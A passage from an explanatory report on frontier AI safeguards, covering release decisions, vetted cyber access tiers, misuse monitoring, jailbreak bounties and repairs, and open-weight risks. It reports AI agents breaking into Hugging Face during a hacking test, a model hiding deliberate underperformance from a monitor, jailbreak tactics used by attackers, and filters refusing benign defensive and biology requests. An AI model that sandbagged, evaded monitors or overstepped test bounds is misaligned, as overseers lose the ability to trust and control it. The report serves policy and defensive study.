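It can also release the model only to vetted users. If vetting let through only two of the 20 attackers, even a model with no safeguards would add 0.016 successes a year, half as many as the safeguarded public version. This makes vetting attractive when legitimate users need the dangerous ability itself, as network defenders do. But the calculation assumes that the two attackers are typical, and people who can get through vetting or steal a vetted account are probably more capable than average.

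Delaying a release keeps the model from legitimate users, and it lowers the risk only if something changes in the meantime. The developer might finish a better classifier, or defenders might use early access to repair vulnerable software. Clymer and colleagues point out that outside defences fit into the same risk model, because they reduce either the damage from an attack or its chance of success.

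If no safeguard or restriction reduces the risk enough, the developer should not release the model. An unreleased model still poses a risk through theft and the company's own use. Withholding a model is the most expensive choice, so a company needs clear rules about when to do it. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Only Anthropic's framework described a role similar to a chief risk officer in detail.

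### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

Within four weeks, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, delayed some of its work and narrowed the release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. It was already dealing with an incident in which its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment.

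OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident and held back a larger training run until 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards for the Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's safety leaders. OpenAI says that this group can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections, and that the company's leadership decides.

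OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users and outside developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI planned to offer more of these functions later through Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders.

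The restriction greatly limited what users could do. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a program proving that a software flaw is exploitable by default, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a network, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The public version therefore blocks a good deal of legitimate defensive work. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similarly low default rates of 5% and 8%, so OpenAI mostly kept an existing restriction on a far more capable model.

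Astra's capabilities remained somewhat uncertain. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's staff saw Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system when they gave it up to 64 helper agents and many hours. Treating Astra as Critical despite the mixed results was the cautious choice.

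The evidence on safeguards is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered the model without classifiers, so the full system should do better. But OpenAI had created the attacks to break earlier models, so the comparison unfairly favours Astra. Half of the attacks at least came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in training.

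OpenAI's automated red team attacked the model together with its other safeguards. One part of this work used about 200,000 computing hours on a standard AI chip, and the attack programs could often see Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI says it added protections against these jailbreaks and is still testing them.

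Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to get past the rules and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI judged that ability with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios also includes attacks on industrial control systems and international finance. A jailbreak that helped an attacker plan such an intrusion might do poorly on ExploitBench.

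Astra's safeguards against biological misuse also became stricter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI's trade-off may be reasonable for weapons that could kill thousands, but biologists will have more of their harmless requests refused.

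The claim that a model behaves in tests as it does in use is harder to support for Astra than for earlier models. OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if the model did this without being told to. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI stresses that the finding comes largely from tests in which staff instructed the model to evade monitoring.

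OpenAI's public account does not state how long an attacker would take to get harmful help or give a limit on the remaining risk. A safety case like Clymer and colleagues' would need both figures. The hours of computing in the account measure OpenAI's effort, not an attacker's. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks but gives no deadline for repairs, which matters when an attack may take 12 hours. The internal report may contain some of this information. OpenAI has good reason to keep details from attackers, but publishing a limit on the risk would not help them.

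*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the phrase "sufficiently minimizing" risk for giving no guidance, since it could describe the right standard for any level of danger. The Astra release supports this criticism. Outsiders can see that OpenAI protected Astra more than its earlier models, but they cannot check whether the protection was enough.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

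Critics can fairly object that an uplift model presents guesses as measurements. Nobody knows how many people will attempt a biological attack next year or how long they will persist. If the model multiplies four inputs and each could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction. A company that wants to release its AI model can pick a convenient value for each input and arrive at a figure below its limit. Clymer and colleagues call their own uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

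They reply that an uncertain risk model is generally more helpful than none. A developer that releases an AI model without any calculation has still made a judgement about how many attackers there are and how long the safeguards will delay them. Stelling and colleagues argue that when a company does not state how much risk it accepts, its choice of safeguards implicitly sets that level, and outsiders cannot easily examine it. A stated limit also lets outsiders see if the company later relaxes its standard.

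Written guesses are better than unwritten ones if the developer can't adjust them to get the answer it wants. It should fix the inputs before it sees the red team's results and let outside experts set the ones that matter most. It should also publish a range instead of a single figure. In the worked example, the uplift runs from 0.032 to 0.076 depending on whether evasion doubles the attacker's time or increases it by half. Because that range includes the limit of 0.05, the developer does not yet know whether the model is safe enough, and it would learn more from further red-teaming than from a better estimate of the damage.

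## After release: access, monitoring and repair

After releasing a model, its developer can give some users more help than others, monitor for misuse and repair safeguards that fail. Separate levels of access matter most in cybersecurity, where the developer can make up for what filters can't detect by checking who users are and relaxing the filters for those it trusts.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

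OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, a vetting programme now called Daybreak. The Daybreak Blue tier is for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for advanced work, such as penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system with its owner's consent). The table shows OpenAI's terms as of 30 November 2026.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
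|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
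| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with a further approval |

Some safeguards still apply to Red users. Once a company is approved, an administrator must enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects before it takes effect. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must also switch it on. Most of an approved company's requests therefore still go through the standard filters.

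In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of requests to write exploits with Daybreak Blue and 2.4% without it. Under these terms, most Blue users can't get the version that scored 92%. On 21 November, OpenAI was still limiting reduced refusals on Astra to Red customers. By 30 November, it had extended them to Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. A company with Blue approval alone still gets the standard safeguards, almost three months after the model's release.

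Anthropic sells the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strict cyber filters, and to selected organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's filters should block.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
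| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

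Anthropic deliberately blocks part of the third category, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to be allowed, so fewer dangerous ones are. Fable 5 has a larger margin than Anthropic's earlier models. A professional penetration tester with Daybreak Red can therefore do work with OpenAI's models that Fable 5 should refuse, regardless of the tester's credentials.

Companies run similar programmes for biologists but have published less about them. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its biological filters. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model available to organisations that had passed its checks. Vetting is probably harder in biology. A security firm can show a contract that names the network it may attack, but checking a virologist's employer and laboratory permits does little to establish why the virologist is asking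 a particular question.

### Who is shut out, and how vetting fails

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is signing in. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, so a self-employed penetration tester has to work through an approved business. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This criterion probably favours well-known companies over students and the volunteers who maintain free software, even though many companies depend on that software.

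A mistaken rejection can be hard to correct. In August 2026, OpenAI told applicants on its help page that they could not retry or appeal, and that support staff could neither change a decision nor explain it. Around the same time, OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed Blue access from the individual accounts involved. It apologised and told people who had received an email about the error to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

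Vetting can also let in the wrong people. An identity check confirms who someone is but is little help in predicting what they will do later. An employee of an approved company might use its access to attack a competitor, or a criminal might take over a vetted account. Security keys prevent a criminal from logging in with a stolen password alone, but they don't prevent an account holder from helping the criminal get in.

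Users give up some privacy in return for access. A researcher who studies government spyware may not want a US company to hold a record that connects their passport to their questions. A conversation about an unrepaired flaw in a bank's software would be valuable to a thief, so many businesses ask for zero data retention, which means the AI company does not keep their requests and answers. Daybreak approval does not include this by default. Customers who have zero data retention and want GPT-6 Cyber must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

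### From an automated flag to a ban

Suppose the five criminals in the earlier intrusion example use a hosted model with ordinary accounts, and a filter flags one of their requests for help getting into a network. The developer's system can block the request immediately, slow it down or send it to a different model. OpenAI uses all three responses for suspected cyber abuse.

An automated review then collects the account's other requests and looks for accounts that share its payment card, device or network address. A single question about who runs a company's computers could come from a salesperson, but the same question about 30 companies, each followed by a request for help getting into that company's computers, is much more suspicious.

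Next, a person reads the conversations and looks for signs that the work is legitimate, such as a training exercise or a client who has agreed to the test. The reviewer needs to know enough about security to recognise these signs. NIST recommends that developers also have red teams attack the detection system from time to time. Without these tests, developers can't tell whether a week with no detected misuse means that nobody misused the model or that the system missed it.

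If the reviewer is unsure whether an account is being misused, the developer can send a warning or remove the account's access to a risky feature while it asks for an explanation. This gives an honest user a chance to reply, but it also alerts an attacker. When the evidence is strong, the developer suspends the account and any others the same people control.

Finding those other accounts makes a large difference. With safeguards on the entry task, the five criminals would succeed in about 1.9 of their 30 attacks a month, or 6.3%. If the developer closes each account after ten days and they open another two days later, they can use the model five-sixths of the time and still succeed in about 1.6 attacks a month. If the developer recognises them each time they come back, they lose nearly all of the model's help.

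The hardest decision is when to refer a user to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user who had described gun violence. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. The Wall Street Journal reported this in February 2026, after the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then said it had changed its criteria for referrals, and that the attacker had used a second account after the ban. With broader criteria, companies might prevent some attacks, but they will also refer novelists and people in distress who have no plan to hurt anyone.

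### The misuse developers have reported

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned organisations under attack and worked with the authorities. It doesn't seem to have said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked before anyone noticed.

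Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers claimed to be doing defensive tests and split the operation into tasks that looked harmless, the two tactics that cyber filters handle worst. But at the campaign's peak, their system made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could do. Monitoring an account's history can detect this pattern even when each request looks innocent.

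Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems, improving its classifiers and starting work on ways to detect automated attacks earlier. Some security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details other defenders would need to check the account or look for the same attackers on their own networks.

Criminals as well as state groups have used AI models in attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of them above $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical information with partners. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024, and that most used AI to do familiar things faster.

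Reports from 2026 suggest that attackers are now learning to jailbreak models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an account that Boko Haram, a terrorist group based in Nigeria, trains members in jailbreaking so that they can repair weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks.

These cases show that serious misuse happens, but not how common it is. Developers publish only what they detect and choose to disclose, so a developer with better monitoring may report more misuse than a careless one. Developers could make their reports more useful by stating how long each case ran before detection and whether the first sign came from their own systems or from an outsider.

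### Bounties and disclosure

Developers also pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who got through all eight questions in its public test in February 2025. Participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on the test, so the prizes came to about $15 an hour, and most participants got nothing. In 2025, OpenAI twice offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for its ten biological questions, once for its ChatGPT agent and later for GPT-5. It doesn't seem to have announced a winner of either prize.

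The lack of a public winner is hard to interpret because both companies require participants in their biological bounty programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already repaired, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings. If a jailbreak works on another company's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that company. The agreements keep dangerous methods from spreading before the company can repair the flaw, but a temporary embargo would do that too.

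Anthropic has looser rules for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement and can tell other affected companies about it. They can also publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government reportedly shut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak.

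Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. When they tried Google's alternative, a feedback button on the model's answers, they had no way to describe a jailbreak method and received no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address, to which Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak in October 2025. He included evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

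A company may also have legal reasons to keep quiet about a danger, because a record that it knew could help someone sue it later. Researchers who look for jailbreaks risk being sued or losing their accounts. NIST recommends that developers promise not to sue or restrict researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's published disclosure rules. It also suggests giving vetted researchers versions of a model with fewer safeguards.

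Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and publish how long repairs take. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has played a similar role for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the same centre. The tool's value will depend on whether AI companies respond to the reports.

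### Repairing a jailbreak

When a report arrives, staff first try to reproduce the jailbreak on the current product and find out which safeguards failed. They also search recent traffic for signs that anyone else has used it. If the danger is serious, they can limit the damage by, for example, lowering a filter's threshold or turning off the affected feature while they work on a proper repair.

Blocking the exact text of a reported attack is quick but does little, because an attacker only has to change a few words. A better repair is to generate many variations of the attack and retrain the classifier on most of them. Staff then test the classifier on the rest to see whether it has learned to recognize the general method.

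Developers also have to repeat the tests on harmless requests. Suppose a repair stops 98% of the variations of a jailbreak but raises false alarms from 0.05% of exchanges to 0.08%. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that adds 3,000 false alarms a day, many of them probably about the subject the repair covers. A developer that repairs dozens of jailbreaks this way could end up with a filter that blocks most toxicologists, even though each repair looked reasonable. It should therefore compare each new version of the filter with the original release as well as the previous version.

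NIST suggests assigning clear responsibility for incidents and practising the response. In a useful drill, someone reports a realistic jailbreak on a Friday evening without telling staff beforehand, and the developer measures how long they take to notice it, limit the damage and install a tested repair. The results would give reviewers evidence of whether the developer can keep promises such as the one-month repair deadline in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Drills may also reveal ordinary problems, such as an unread mailbox or only one employee being authorised to switch off a feature.

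### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

A developer with several unresolved jailbreak reports has to decide which jailbreak to fix first, and companies have graded jailbreaks by different rules. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a common scale for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3. The last column scores an invented jailbreak that helps people find flaws in websites.

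| Score | 0 means | 3 means | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as useful as the model without safeguards | 2: clearly better than free tools, but below the unguarded model |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 2: works on many websites, but for one kind of task |
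| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it throughout | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 3: a beginner can follow it |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 1: a specialist needed several weeks |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds the severity and likelihood totals to get a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can change that rating. The invented case gets 4 points for severity and 4 for likelihood, for a total of 8 out of 12.

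Suppose the developer's own rule is to repair anything scoring 7 to 9 points within three days, and to restrict the affected feature within hours at 10 or more. The jailbreak starts with a three-day deadline. If someone then posts it online, its score for ease of discovery rises from 1 to 3 and its total from 8 to 10, so staff have to restrict the feature within hours even though the jailbreak hasn't changed. A developer that uses the framework to set deadlines therefore needs to keep watching public forums after it has graded a report.

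The score can also fall without any repair. If a free tool appears that finds the same flaws equally well, capability gain drops to 0, and under the framework the jailbreak becomes a matter for ordinary security practices. Anthropic's earlier draft scale, published in July, works similarly. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

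This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it raises the dispute over marginal risk again because, as Tom's Hardware notes, the existing alternatives can include other models with weaker safeguards. A second grade against a fixed baseline would also help here, by showing whether grades were falling only because competitors had neglected their filters.

The developer also usually grades its own failures, which gives it a reason to choose low scores. Anthropic's draft lets staff raise the calculated grade, for example when no repair will be available soon, but not lower it. This limits one kind of manipulation, though staff still choose the scores used in the calculation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert.

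The framework covers only cyberattacks. Business Standard reports that the forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The forum advises against relying on the scale before then.

### What monitoring cannot see

With zero data retention, a developer can still check each request as it arrives, but it has no stored history to search when a new jailbreak becomes known. It may therefore never learn whether anyone used the jailbreak before the repair. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI has warned that it may restrict its more permissive cyber models for customers with zero data retention and on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and their purpose. OpenAI's November terms list only GPT-5.6 models for Daybreak on Amazon's Bedrock service.

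Resold access causes a similar problem. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may send thousands of people's requests through a single account. The model's developer then can't tell whether twenty suspicious requests came from one person or twenty, and closing the account would also cut off every innocent customer. OpenAI bans resale of Daybreak access, but a reseller that breaks this rule has good reason to make its traffic look like one company's work. For ordinary access, the developer can require resellers to attach an anonymous code to each customer's requests, so it can follow one person's behaviour without knowing their name.

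Attackers can also divide their work among companies. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user connected with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later came back for help editing a progress report, and OpenAI learned only from that report that the campaign had apparently gone ahead with other tools.

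In the earlier calculation, twenty suspicious requests from one user meant an attack was about 91% likely, while ten meant it was only about 1% likely. If an attacker sends ten to one company and ten to another, neither company has much reason to act. The companies could recognise the attack only by combining their records. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share information about jailbreaks and other threats, but sharing the histories of individual customers would be much more intrusive, and nearly all of those customers would be innocent.

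## Models whose weights are public or stolen

A developer can close an account or repair a filter only while it runs the model itself. Most of the safeguards are on the developer's computers, so someone who downloads or steals the weights can run the model without them.

### What an attacker's copy keeps

| Safeguard | What happens once an attacker has the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The attacker leaves them out |
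| Identity checks and bans | The attacker needs no account |
| Monitoring | The developer sees none of the requests |
| Repairs | The developer can publish a safer version, but the attacker can keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | The developer can't delete other people's copies |
| Refusal training | It works until someone retrains the model |
| Knowledge missing because of data filtering | It stays missing until someone supplies it through retraining, a prompt or a search tool |
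| Resistance to retraining | It adds to the attacker's time and costs, so far by modest amounts |

The loss of monitoring is serious because the developer of an open-weight model would not detect dangerous work done with it on a private computer. With a hosted model, the developer can sometimes intervene. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported accounts.

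Refusals don't make up for this. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals with almost no effort.

The size of the largest models is a temporary obstacle to misuse. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 750 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Most attackers would have to rent hardware or use a company that hosts the model, and that company could check its customers. But the research institute Epoch AI found in 2025, in work listed in its *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for consumer graphics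 cards match the leading models within a year.

Honest users can also lose safeguards without noticing. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that retraining, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance. They advise businesses to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file is the one the developer published, and to add the filters and monitoring that a hosted service would provide.

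### Retraining the model before release

A refusal rate measured on the published version of an open-weight model is of little use, because the developer needs to know what the model can do after a capable attacker has changed it. The developer first decides what skills, data and money to assume the attacker has. It then retrains the model to stop refusing and to do better at the harmful task, gives it suitable tools and repeats the capability tests. It has to compare the scores with both its danger threshold and the scores of models that anyone can already download.

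Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could retrain it extensively, with strong AI skills, data on the harmful subject and at least $1 million worth of computing. Using OpenAI's own training tools, the researchers reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero in one round of training, without hurting general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

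They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold. In biology, they also compared them with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss and o3 | Retrained gpt-oss and other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with the best |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse, and below human experts | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
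| Written questions on biological threats | Worse, though above human experts | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

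OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High capability in biology, chemistry or cyber. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what was available.

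This was a much harder test than counting refusals, and the assumed budget was large. But most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with far less money might achieve most of that improvement too.

The researchers did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is safer than making it look less dangerous. Other choices could have led them to miss a danger. The cyber training data contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the researchers did not restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They found that the filtering had little visible effect, but it only cut the biology text from several sources by about half, a much weaker measure than removing it. gpt-oss did roughly as well on biology as o4-mini,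 a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

The reassurance also depends on o3 being safely below the threshold. Three months after o3's release, OpenAI was treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. Attackers can keep released weights for years while training methods and tools improve, so an open release needs a wider margin of safety than a hosted one.

In the earlier worked example, the safeguarded hosted model added 0.032 successful attacks a year and the unguarded model added 0.164. A developer that publishes the weights has to assume the 0.164, or a higher figure if retraining makes the model more capable. But if an equally dangerous open-weight model is already available, the new one would add almost no attacks, though Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk as well.

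### Whose attack to imitate

Zhang proposed the six-attribute attacker profiles mainly for open-weight developers, who can't correct a release afterwards. Developers would set the profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. This would make it harder to choose a profile that makes the results look good after seeing them. Developers would also use the attacker's time and money to help decide whether to count success within five attempts or a hundred.

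A model's usefulness to an attacker can depend on how many attempts the attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker searching downloaded software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

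Developers of open-weight models should probably write separate profiles for the person who retrains the model and the person who uses it. One skilled volunteer can remove a model's refusals and post the result publicly, as people have already done with many open models. Novices can then use a model they couldn't have retrained themselves. A test that gives the attacker only a novice's skills would miss this.

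### What developers did in 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, it tested and strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were out, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

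Z.ai then published the weights. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores on cyber tests but no results from attempts to retrain the model for harm or to defeat its refusals. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, but outsiders can't use unpublished results to judge its decision to release the weights.

The card also casts some doubt on OpenAI's finding that retraining adds little cyber ability. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from later training. Its score for exploit writing on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai says this ability developed faster than it expected. Few attackers could match a company's training effort, but a well-funded group could have started from GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public.

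The danger became clearer after release. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, cites a joint US and UK government evaluation from July of a different model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. On the 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. The article suggests that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But in Z.ai's own tests a month later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 only 32.2.

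Other developers have started to set rules for themselves. Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, published two open-weight models and then explained its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company considers whether the model is safe and whether the people and systems that would have to cope with it are ready, then chooses the most open form of release the evidence supports. Zhang had found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek disclosed little about the attackers they had in mind. In December DeepSeek published a risk framework that includes restrictions on releasing weights, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports.

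### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer the model through a hosted service first and publish the weights later. While the model is hosted, the developer can watch how people misuse it and can still cancel the open release. Defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have unrestricted copies. As an intermediate step, the developer can give the weights to vetted researchers, who can test whether the model can be retrained for harm.

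Hosted use alone reveals little about what a model could do after retraining, and a patient attacker will wait for the weights to be published. Each stage of the release should therefore last long enough for the work that must be done before the next one. Two weeks may be enough for a few software projects to write fixes, but hospitals and small businesses often take much longer to install them. Developers should also test what the model can do after retraining before they publish the weights.

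### The case for open weights and the case against

People who use open-weight models can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study the model's internals, which some safety work requires. Open weights also let many companies host the same model and compete on price. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that US developers release capable open models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The proposal is partly meant to give businesses an alternative to Chinese models.

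Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged governments not to prohibit open weights and argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

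Opponents reply that attackers adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, who opposes open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned after the launch of GLM-5.3 that open models with near-leading cyber skills would probably speed up attacks considerably. OpenAI sells access to closed models, while NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open ones, so both sides have money at stake.

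The strongest argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it, whereas a developer can restrict a hosted model the same day it proves more dangerous than expected. The strongest argument for release is that withholding a model prevents little if attackers already have an equivalent. Both arguments can be right, but for different releases. Releasing a model slightly better than ten other open models adds little risk, but releasing the first one that gives novices serious help with a biological weapon could add a great deal.

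### How far open models lag behind

Open models trail closed ones by months, which limits how long safeguards on a hosted model can keep a given ability from attackers. Epoch AI compares models with an index that combines many tests. The table shows its estimates alongside AISI's.

| Source and date | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
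| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

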